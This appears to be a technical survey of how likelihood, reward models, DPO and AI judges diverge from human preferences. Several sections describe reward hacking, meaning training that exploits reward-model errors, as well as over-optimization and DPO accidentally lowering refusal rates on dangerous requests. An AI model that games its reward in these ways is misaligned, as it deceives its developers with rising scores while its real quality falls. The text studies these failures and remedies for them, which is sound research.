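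Even where loss and task results move together, loss may not be the best basis for predicting those results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted benchmark accuracy for models with up to 17 billion parameters. Predicting accuracy directly from the amount of training worked better than predicting loss first and then accuracy from loss, because the errors of the two steps compound. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict task results from the model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens, rather than its average loss.

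## How preference training lowers likelihood on human text

Training a language model on human preferences usually makes people like its answers more but makes it worse at predicting what people write. This happens when training shifts probability from text that people commonly write to text that raters prefer. Many human answers to a question are hasty or incomplete, so a model that gives only excellent answers assigns them a low probability.

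### The optimum of KL-regularized training

When developers train against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If p is the starting model, q the model in training and r the reward, training adjusts q to maximize

average r(y) over texts from q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible q has a simple formula:

p₊(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

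Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for p(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p₊)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second is zero when q equals p₊ and positive otherwise, so p₊ gives the highest value.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with base-model probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.6, 2.22 and 5.46, and dividing these by their sum, 8.28, gives the new probabilities. The table also includes a stronger and a weaker penalty, and its perplexities are calculated with each answer as one token.

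| | A | B | C | Average reward | Perplexity on text from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 2.45 |
| β = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 3.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 1.59 | 7.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.2% | 5% | 95% | 1.94 | 105 |

With β = 0.5, the average reward and the perplexity both triple. The rise in perplexity is expected, because training now optimizes reward instead of prediction. No model can predict text from the base model better than the base model itself, so any change raises the loss on that text. Halving β to 0.25 adds only 0.35 to the reward but multiplies the perplexity by 14.

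The formula also gives the change in loss on any other collection of text:

new loss − old loss = log Z − (average reward of the text) / β

The loss therefore decreases for text whose average reward is above β log Z, which is 1.06 in the example with β = 0.5. If the test set contained only answer C, perplexity would fall from 10 to 1.5. A developer may see likelihood rise on carefully written expert answers and fall on ordinary web pages during the same training run.

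### Perplexity before and after preference training

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared preference-trained versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, news and conversations with chatbots. The preference-trained models had consistently higher perplexity, even on the conversations. After further training of both kinds of model on each collection, the base models still predicted it better, so the loss was not easy to reverse.

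The preference-trained models gave their most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on their own output, while the base models stayed well below 0.7 on theirs. Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs to predict its own later text to write a long, coherent answer, and that this conflicts with predicting text written by others. That may be true, but the perplexity results are weak evidence for it, because the formula for p₊ predicts higher perplexity on ordinary text even if the model does not plan ahead.

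Developers can limit the damage by keeping some likelihood training. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human comparisons. Preference training had made the model worse on some standard language benchmarks, so OpenAI added a term that rewards high likelihood on the original training text. The term had little effect on raters' preferences. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

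### Supervised tuning past the lowest loss

Likelihood and human preference can also diverge without preference training. Before training InstructGPT on comparisons, OpenAI used supervised tuning, which trains a model on example answers with the ordinary likelihood objective. Loss on held-out examples began to rise after one epoch (one pass through the data), which is normally a reason to stop. OpenAI trained for 16 epochs anyway because reward model scores and human preference ratings kept improving, and it chose the final supervised model by reward model score.

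Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw the same pattern in *LIMA*, where they tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Perplexity did not correlate with the quality of its answers, so they picked a version from between the 5th and 10th epochs by hand, using 50 held-out prompts. In a separate check, perplexity on held-out answers from the website Stack Exchange rose during training, and so did ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers. People rated the tuned model's answers as at least equal to those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65% of cases.

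Overconfidence can explain this. Like the narrow model in the email example, a tuned model can put nearly all its probability on one of several good answers. That raises its loss on human text but doesn't make its output worse.

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) took this to an extreme by training models for 20 epochs on 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the loss on those passages was almost zero. People then compared the models' continuations of stories, news and Wikipedia articles with the original human text. The table gives the share of continuations that people rated at least as good as the original, for texts of 256 tokens.

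| Llama 3.1 model | Decoding | Perplexity on the prompts | At least as good as human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Greedy | 36 | 25.6% |
| 8B | Nucleus sampling | 36 | 38.5% |
| 8B, hyperfitted | Greedy | 389 | 42.9% |
| 70B | Greedy | 29 | 34.4% |
| 70B, hyperfitted | Greedy | 255 | 52.4% |

Hyperfitting raised perplexity about tenfold, while people's ratings improved. However, sampling already fixes much of the repetition that greedy search produces. Hyperfitting improved the 8B model's result by only about 4 points over sampling, and it made no difference for texts half as long. The gains over sampling were larger for two other models, at 10 and 13 points.

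Hyperfitting also does more than make a model confident. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) sharpened an ordinary model's probabilities to match a hyperfitted model's confidence, but did not get the same variety in the text. Sharpening leaves the most probable token unchanged, so it can't alter the output of greedy search. To alter that output, hyperfitting must change which token is most probable.

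Later studies of supervised tuning disagree about how useful the extra epochs are. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), models tuned on four commercial tasks reached their lowest loss after about two epochs. Further training did not improve the scores an AI judge gave their work, and it weakened their general ability to follow instructions. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that accuracy on problems like those in the tuning data rose until about the eighth epoch, but accuracy on other kinds of problems peaked between the second and fourth.

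*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found the opposite after tuning an 8-billion-parameter model for 50 epochs to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation. Validation loss reached its minimum within a few epochs, but task success could keep improving long afterwards, even on test tasks harder than the training tasks. Success also occasionally dropped sharply late in training, so more epochs were not a safe default.

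Loss is a better indicator of text quality before it reaches its minimum. O'Neill and colleagues trained 220 models for a single epoch with different learning rates and batch sizes. Among models with the same starting point, data and tuning method, those with lower loss tended to get better scores from the judge, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. Among nine untuned models from two families, the correlation was only −0.35, because Llama models had lower loss than similar-sized Qwen models on some tasks but got worse scores.

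How useful validation loss is as a guide also depends on what the developer wants from the model. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) measured how often at least one of 100 attempts at a programming problem succeeds, and the epoch with the lowest validation loss was among the best by this measure. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that loss predicts results after reinforcement learning, which also depends on the model keeping many possible solutions.

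Even when loss is a poor guide, another measure isn't necessarily better. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared several ways of choosing among saved versions of a model. When versions were chosen by accuracy, raising the number of validation questions from 32 to 1,024 improved the result by 0.87 percentage points, but it remained unclear whether this was better than keeping the last version.

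### Average reward against average probability

The three-answer example showed that training for reward lowers the likelihood of ordinary text. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, proved a related result about the texts that the trained model writes. Taking logarithms of the formula for p₊ gives

log p₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

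Now average this over many texts sampled from p₊. By the law of large numbers, the left side approaches −H(p₊), where H is the entropy, so

average log p(y) + average r(y)/β ≈ log Z − H(p₊)

The right side of this equation is constant, so if two large samples both satisfy it, the one with the higher average reward must have the lower average log-probability under the base model. With β = 0.5, each extra point of average reward corresponds to an average log-probability that is two nats lower per text.

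The proof also shows that the probability of a sample of N texts differing from the constant by more than ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of the texts' information content under the trained model. Tan and colleagues show that V is finite for transformers and derive a second bound on this probability that shrinks exponentially with N.

To test the trade-off, they used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to be helpful. They sampled two answers to each of 1,000 prompts under each of 25 settings, using five sampling methods at five temperatures. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more frequent. They then resampled the answers from each setting into large collections and calculated each collection's average reward and average log-probability under the base model. The two averages had a correlation of −0.93 across collections, whereas reward and log-probability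 had a rank correlation of +0.38 across single texts.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend among individual cases reverses among group averages. Suppose one setting produces two texts, with log-probabilities of −20 and −100 and rewards of 3 and −1 respectively. Another produces texts with log-probabilities of −30 and −110 and rewards of 3.2 and −0.8. Among the four texts, the two more probable ones have much higher rewards. But from the first setting to the second, the average log-probability falls from −60 to −70 while the average reward rises from 1.0 to 1.2.

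Both correlations can therefore be right. The +0.38 is relevant to choosing between individual answers, and the −0.93 to choosing a temperature. In this experiment, higher temperatures produced text that was less probable under the base model and had a higher average reward.

"Quality" in the paper means the score from the reward model that the developers used in training. No person rated any of these texts, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the less probable collections.

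The proof also explains less of the measured correlation than it seems to. Averaging independent samples from one fixed distribution doesn't change the correlation between two quantities, so the reversal must come from differences between the 25 settings. Collections from the same setting were so large that they barely differed, so the −0.93 correlation is effectively based on 25 points. The proof covers only samples from a single distribution, and changing the temperature changes the distribution.

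Tan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.97 for a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). They used the model's implicit reward, which depends on the ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's. A low base probability raises this reward by definition, so some negative correlation was built in.

### When even the preferred answer loses probability

DPO starts from the same optimum. Solving the formula for p₊ for the reward gives

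r(y) = β log [p₊(y)/p(y)] + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown term β log Z cancels out. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, this gives a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model q:

loss = −log σ(β × {log [q(w)/p(w)] − log [q(l)/p(l)]})

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

This loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose both start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10, so training appears to have worked. But the total probability of all other answers, which nobody has compared with anything, has grown from 80% to 94.5%.

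Several groups, including Arka Pal and colleagues, reported in 2024 that preferred answers often lose probability during DPO. Later that year, Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same drop on test data, so it isn't limited to the answers used in training.

A fall in likelihood can be a reasonable correction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a small DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more comparisons than the model's current probabilities imply, and lowers it if the answer wins fewer. An answer that wins 60% of its comparisons will lose probability if the model's probabilities imply 80%.

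Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers. Razin and colleagues trained small models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more likely.

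This can happen because of how the model's token vectors are arranged. A language model represents each token as a vector and scores it by how well that vector matches the model's internal state. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred token is "No", with vector (3, 1), and the rejected token is "Never", with vector (4, −1). "Yes" is (−3, 0), and the first number stands for negativity. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2). Adding it to the state raises the score of "Yes" by 3 and lowers the score of "No" by 1, if the token vectors stay fixed. "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving toward "Yes".

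For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called CHES. If h(w) and h(l) are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers, then

CHES = h(w) · h(l) − h(w) · h(w)

Higher CHES scores predict more displacement. In a test on five sets of 512 pairs from a standard preference dataset, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, ranking the sets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

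The most serious harm appeared when researchers trained models to refuse dangerous requests. Because the models already refused most of the time, more than 70% of the training pairs contained two refusals. Although the training aimed only to increase refusals, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred answers also raised them, but by less.

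These were small models on a narrow task, and Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, where displacement may usually be harmless. Developers can check whether it was harmless by reading the trained model's outputs, since the loss doesn't show which outputs became more likely.

Keeping the preferred answers highly probable isn't a reliable goal either. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two similar methods. Higher likelihood for preferred answers did not consistently lead to a higher win rate against other chatbots, and a curve that could rise and fall fitted the results about 25% better than a straight line. Higher likelihood went with better recall of facts, and slightly lower likelihood with more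 varied output and better results on new prompts. The study used a reward model to determine the wins, so these results may partly reflect that model's biases.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that likelihood has fallen too far. One is a decline in the total probability of the ten most probable tokens, which means the model is starting to pick tokens almost at random. The other is a fall in the entropy among those ten tokens after a period of rising. The entropy first rises because the preferred tokens become less dominant over the alternatives, then falls once other tokens have become dominant. Both signs take little compute to monitor, and they can reveal a problem before the over-optimization that Rafailov and colleagues found in these methods becomes obvious in the output.

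### Lost calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Likelihood training encourages this because the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Preference training does not have this property. Suppose a base model correctly gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%, and a reward model scores the first one point higher. With β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the first answer's odds by 7.39, which raises its probability to 95% even though it is still right only 70% of the time.

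*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the version with supervised tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but calibration got worse at the stage the theory predicts.

The damage is at least partly reversible. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further tuning on domain-specific knowledge reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy in preference-trained models from 14–20% to 2–7%. The models' language ability and knowledge stayed the same or improved. Developers who rely on a model's probabilities need to measure calibration after preference training, because human preference ratings don't measure it.

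### Lost diversity

Preference training can also remove good answers, even when the reward model is accurate and training works as designed. Suppose 60% of people prefer one style of answer, 40% prefer another, and the base model uses each style half the time. A perfectly accurate Bradley–Terry reward model scores the majority's style 0.41 points higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses that style 98% of the time, leaving 2% for the style that 40% of people prefer.

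*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse and proposes replacing the KL penalty with one that makes the model's answers match the spread of people's preferences. The first version of this method failed to produce natural text, and perplexity correctly reflected the failure. A small model trained with it had a perplexity of 2,344 on test samples, compared with 7.24 for the same model trained with the usual penalty. The paper suggests that the reward model gave some reward to meaningless text, which the usual penalty would have kept improbable.

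Real models show this loss of variety. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from a preference-trained model. On average, a prompt's most common 10-gram appeared in 60 of its 100 answers. Answers to the same prompt shared fixed phrases in the same order, with more varied text between them.

Supervised tuning causes some of this narrowing. Likelihood training teaches a model to imitate its data, so a model tuned on narrow data produces narrow output. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured the perplexity of a small model on its own output, which falls as the output becomes more predictable. Perplexity was 7.10 before any tuning and 6.32 after supervised tuning. Further training lowered it to 6.25 with reinforcement learning or 6.15 with DPO. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that the better a model fitted its supervised tuning data, the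 less its answers varied in meaning. Answers also varied less with more tuning examples, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones after tuning.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) summarizes related findings from 2025. Tuned models were more often right on the first attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. Raising the temperature could not restore the diversity that training had removed. But another study that counted only high-quality outputs found that preference-trained models were more diverse. Much of a base model's variety may consist of bad answers, which are better lost. Developers should therefore measure diversity among acceptable answers, because a count of all distinct outputs includes new mistakes as well as new ideas.

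The loss matters more when a model has to represent people rather than assist them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tested how well models predicted human behavior. Base models did better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, although the differences were small on average. The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models grew over successive generations as the base models improved. The paper argues that overconfidence alone can't explain the gap, because making a model more confident in its first choice doesn't change what that choice is. A base model may therefore be better for simulating survey respondents, even though people would much rather talk to the tuned one.

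### Which signal to believe

| Situation | Likelihood on human text | Preference score | Why | What to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning before the lowest loss, same model, data and method | Rises | Usually rises | Better imitation of good examples | Either |
| Supervised tuning past the lowest loss | Falls | Holds or rises | Overconfidence in wording that is still good | Human ratings, with tests on unfamiliar tasks; the loss if reinforcement learning comes next |
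| Moderate preference training | Falls on ordinary text, may rise on excellent text | Rises | Preferred text is the new target | Human ratings for an assistant; likelihood for a model that has to predict people |
| Too much training on a reward model | Falls | The reward model's score rises, human ratings fall | Training exploits the reward model's errors | New human ratings |
| DPO on pairs of similar answers | Falls, even for preferred answers | The gap between the answers grows, but behavior may get worse | Probability moves to answers outside the pairs | Samples of the model's output |
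| Training without a penalty that keeps text natural | Collapses | Unreliable | The reward model gives credit to meaningless text | Likelihood, as an alarm |
| Use of the model's probabilities as confidence | Falls | Rises | Training rewards the favored answer beyond its chance of being right | Accuracy at each level of confidence |

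## Combining cheap scores with human ratings, and choosing a training signal

Even a flawed automatic score can reduce the number of human ratings a developer needs, as long as people rate a random sample of the outputs. Automatic scores are now very cheap. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI judge predicted users' ratings of 68,371 chatbot responses for about six dollars in total. At that price, a developer can score every output and spend the rest of the budget on human ratings to measure the scores' errors.

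### Prediction-powered evaluation

In prediction-powered evaluation, a metric scores all the outputs, people rate a random sample, and the sample corrects the metric's bias:

estimate = λ × (average metric score of unrated outputs) + average of (human score − λ × metric score) over rated outputs

Suppose an assistant writes 10,100 summaries and people rate 100 of them, giving an average of 70. The metric averages 78 on those 100 and 80 on the other 10,000. With λ = 1, the estimate is 80 + (70 − 78) = 72. It is higher than the raters' average because the sample's lower metric average suggests that it was slightly worse than the rest. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 71, and with λ = 0, the metric has no influence and the estimate is 70.

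The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. The metric's average has the same expected value on the rated and unrated outputs, so its bias cancels. The choice of λ affects only the precision. When there are many more unrated outputs than rated ones, the best value is the slope of the line that predicts human scores h from metric scores m, Cov(h, m)/Var(m). The variance of the estimate is then

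Var(h) × (1 − ρ²) / n

where n is the number of ratings and ρ the correlation between h and m. Without the metric, it would be Var(h)/n. The metric therefore saves a share ρ² of the ratings. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter, so 300 ratings are as precise as 400 would have been, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%.

To compare two systems, developers replace each score with the difference between the systems' scores on the same source text. The share saved is then the squared correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in metric scores.

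In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this on six WMT datasets in which people had rated every translation. They treated the full set of ratings as the truth, then repeatedly sampled 20 to 200 texts with their ratings and 800 with the ratings hidden. Intervals calculated from GEMBA scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Prediction-powered intervals using the same scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone. Even BLEU narrowed the intervals a little, though MetricX narrowed them much more.

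Rating both systems on the same texts also matters, because using different texts for each raised the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With few ratings, the standard significance test can produce too many false positives, so Gao, Sicilia and Shi recommend a permutation test.

The method corrects a metric's bias relative to the raters, but not the raters' own bias, which Wei and Jia also had to assume was zero.

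### Why the savings are limited

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already tried this approach under its older statistical name, control variates. They collected 10,000 human judgments of news summaries and answers to questions. The metrics of the time reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%. ROUGE-L's correlation with human judgments of one system's answers was 0.31, which implies a saving of about 10% under the squared-correlation rule.

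Noise in the ratings was the other obstacle. If γ is the variance between raters divided by the variance in true quality, and ρ is now the metric's correlation with true quality, the share saved is

ρ² / (1 + γ)

For overall ratings of summaries, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric would only have halved the number of ratings needed. If the ratings had been noiseless, the existing metrics would have reduced that number by roughly 30% to 40%. γ fell to 0.36 when workers instead corrected each summary and the amount they changed was measured. But a correction cost $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating. At those prices, the formula implies that corrections would be about as cheap as ratings for the same relative precision only if the metric were perfect.

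Modern AI judges correlate better with people, but the number of human labels they can save is still limited. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge marks each answer right or wrong and is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels is at most 0.5. As a result, no unbiased method of combining these verdicts with a random sample of true labels can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

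A judge's agreement rate is a poor guide to how many human labels it can save. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that approves every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its verdicts have no correlation with correctness, so it saves no labels. A judge that rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones also has 90% agreement, but its squared correlation with correctness is 0.44, the highest possible at that level of agreement.

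In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The theorem doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering. Checking whether a report supports one sentence of a summary may be easier than writing the summary, so the reduction could be larger there.

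### Why a corrected average is not a safe reward

In the example with 10,100 summaries, the correction lowers the metric's average by 8 points. Subtracting 8 from every score would not change the summaries' ranking, so a developer choosing the best of 16 would pick the same one, and training would favor the same outputs. Training also changes what the system writes, so a correction measured before training may be wrong afterwards.

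Prediction-powered evaluation still works on the trained system if people rate a new random sample of its output. If training has exploited the metric, the metric will probably correlate less with human ratings and the method will save fewer ratings, but the estimate won't be biased in the metric's favor. Making the reward safer requires other methods.

### Evaluating with a different metric

The simplest safeguard is to evaluate a system with a metric that wasn't used in its training, but Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics often share errors. Pombal and colleagues used COMET to choose English–Chinese translations and compared them with the same model's ordinary output. Where the chrF score had not changed, the COMET score rose by almost two points on average. Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but by less.

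At WMT24, a system called Tower-v2 used COMET in this way, and automatic metrics ranked it first in every language pair, but human raters did not. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric ranked Tower-v2 against other systems. Soft pairwise accuracy was 0.828 for COMET, 0.822 for MetricX and 0.820 for XCOMET, so switching to either of the other neural metrics brought no improvement. It was only 0.596 for chrF, which was hardly affected by tuned systems at WMT25, so a metric unrelated to the training metric can still be inaccurate.

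Pombal and colleagues propose a correction that uses a translation's scores on other metrics to predict the COMET score it would normally get. The correction raised accuracy from 0.678 to 0.685 in comparisons with the strongest systems and made almost no difference overall, so human ratings are still needed.

Reward models have the same problem. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated trained models with both a larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons as the original, and a general-purpose language model that wasn't trained on them. The general-purpose model's ratings showed more over-optimization. So an evaluator from a different company, with different training data, is a better choice than a larger version of the reward model.

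### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores, so that one model's mistake has less effect. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built on different language models scored the same 16 outputs, they gave their highest scores to different outputs more than half the time.

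Summaries of Reddit posts chosen with a single reward model beat those from the starting model 85.3% of the time, according to the larger reward model. An ensemble of five reward models built on the same language model reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five built on different language models reached 90%. The second ensemble is much more expensive because a developer has to train several language models from scratch.

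Neither kind of ensemble helps when all its members make the same mistake. Training with an ensemble doubled both the length of the Reddit summaries and the length of the longest passage they copied from the post. In a chatbot experiment, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human comparison data to about 50% after training. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed many of their numbers, since a summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The reward models agreed in all of these cases, so disagreement between them gave no warning. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves outputs so far from the rated examples that every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

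### KL limits and early stopping

A KL limit keeps the trained model close to the starting model, whose outputs the reward model can usually score well. The limit gives less protection when the reward model can make extreme errors. Suppose the starting model writes a certain meaningless text once in a million outputs, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points above average. A model that writes this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting model has a KL divergence of only about 0.08 from it, but its average reward is 10 points higher.

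Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning huge errors are not extremely rare, a model can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty keeps improving quality.

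The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found nothing like the example above. Producing the best text from that search in 1% of outputs would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about extreme scores, but Kwa and colleagues expect errors in practice not to be independent of quality. A reward model that slightly overrates long summaries can cause harm without any extreme scores.

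*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL limit restricts the damage without fixing the reward, and that some recent large-scale training works without an explicit penalty. Another option is to reset the reference point during training, so that the penalty measures distance from a recent version of the model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting worked better than weakening the penalty. Outside checks matter more with resets, because the model can move further in total.

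Early stopping needs a measure of quality other than the reward. *Critical-State RL* (2026) gives an artificial example in which true quality peaks at 0.565 after 10 steps and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the proxy keeps rising. Stopping when noisy measurements of true quality stop improving gives an average quality of 0.560. Stopping when the proxy stops improving takes twice as many steps and gives 0.547. This is nearly as good, but only because the proxy levels off in the example, and a reward that kept rising would never trigger the rule.

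*EvalStop* (2026) stops training when scores on separate evaluations get worse. In simulations, 98% of its alarms were correct and it stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. It has no results from real training yet, and it can't detect a problem that the evaluations don't measure.

### New ratings of the current model's output

Fresh human ratings address the cause of over-optimization more directly, because they cover the kinds of text the system has learned to write. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model's first training examples come from the initial model and include few very good outputs, so the reward model's high scores are the least reliable. However, repeated rounds of rating are expensive.

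Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training. In each round, a model generated new responses, a large reward model compared them in place of human raters, and a smaller reward model was trained on the comparisons. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but for most variants the gains were small after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original model was also reliable, whereas models started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

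The language model had only 410 million parameters, and the simulated rater was perfectly consistent. Real raters get tired, disagree and respond to confident wording, and over repeated rounds the system would learn to exploit those weaknesses too.

### Challenge sets, references and checkable answers

A challenge set contains examples built to expose a particular weakness, such as pairs of summaries that differ in one number. Lavie and colleagues report that the challenge sets at WMT25 revealed systematic gender bias, unstable scores for very poor translations, and metrics that could give high scores to fluent but irrelevant text. A challenge set covers only failures that somebody has thought of, so developers need to add examples of new failures they find in optimized outputs.

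References and checkable answers give the reward information that a scorer might lack, which is why BLEU could work as a reward in BLEUBERI. But they need checking too. In the question-answering data that Chaganty and colleagues used, annotators judged only 73.5% of the reference answers correct, about 2 percentage points higher than for the best system. A checkable answer also covers only part of the task. For example, a program can confirm that every number in a summary appears in the source, but not that the summary includes the numbers a reader needs.

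### A worked choice: a summarization assistant

Suppose a team is developing an assistant that summarizes building inspection reports in about 100 words. Users need the summaries to include every safety defect and nothing invented. The team has 3,000 summaries written by its own inspectors and can afford several thousand human comparisons. It is considering held-out loss, a reward model and an AI judge as training signals.

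Held-out loss is suitable for the first stage, supervised tuning on the inspectors' summaries. The team can use it to choose a learning rate and compare similar runs, and can use human ratings to decide how long to train. After this stage, loss is a poor signal because a wrong floor number barely changes it, and a model achieves the best possible loss by imitating the inspectors, including their omissions.

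For the second stage, it is better to train against the reward model and evaluate with the AI judge. AI judges often give several good summaries the same top score, which provides little signal for training. A judge is also more useful as an independent measure if nobody has trained on its scores. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were too few to train a useful reward model. A team with so few should train against the AI judge instead and evaluate with a second judge, preferably from another company.

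Before training, the team should have people compare several summaries of each of 200 reports and check how often each signal agrees with them. The test should include trivial baselines, such as always preferring the longer summary. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, always giving the most common label scored 48.8 on the naturalness of French text, and the best judge scored 32.9. The ranking of judges also depended on the prompt, and the same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. The team should therefore try several prompts on one set of reports, choose the best one, and test it unchanged on another set.

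Removing a signal's preference for length is sometimes a mistake. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between length and human scores on the SummEval summaries, and correcting for length made the best ones harder to identify. But training on a signal that prefers length can double the length of the summaries, even if that preference is correct for ordinary ones. Because the users want about 100 words, the team can enforce that limit directly and compare only summaries of similar length.

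Next, the team plants errors in good summaries. It changes a floor number, deletes a "not", removes the mention of a blocked fire exit or adds a plausible but invented defect. The reward model should nearly always score the damaged version lower than the original. If it misses invented defects, the team can add a separate check of each sentence against the report. It should also check that the summary mentions every serious defect, or training may produce summaries that say very little.

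Finally, the team can preview over-optimization by letting the reward model choose among more and more candidates. For each setting, people compare the chosen summaries with ordinary ones on 400 reports. Suppose these are the win rates:

| Candidates | Predicted by the reward model | AI judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| 16 | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| 64 | 74% | 70% | 64% |
| 256 | 78% | 71% | 59% |

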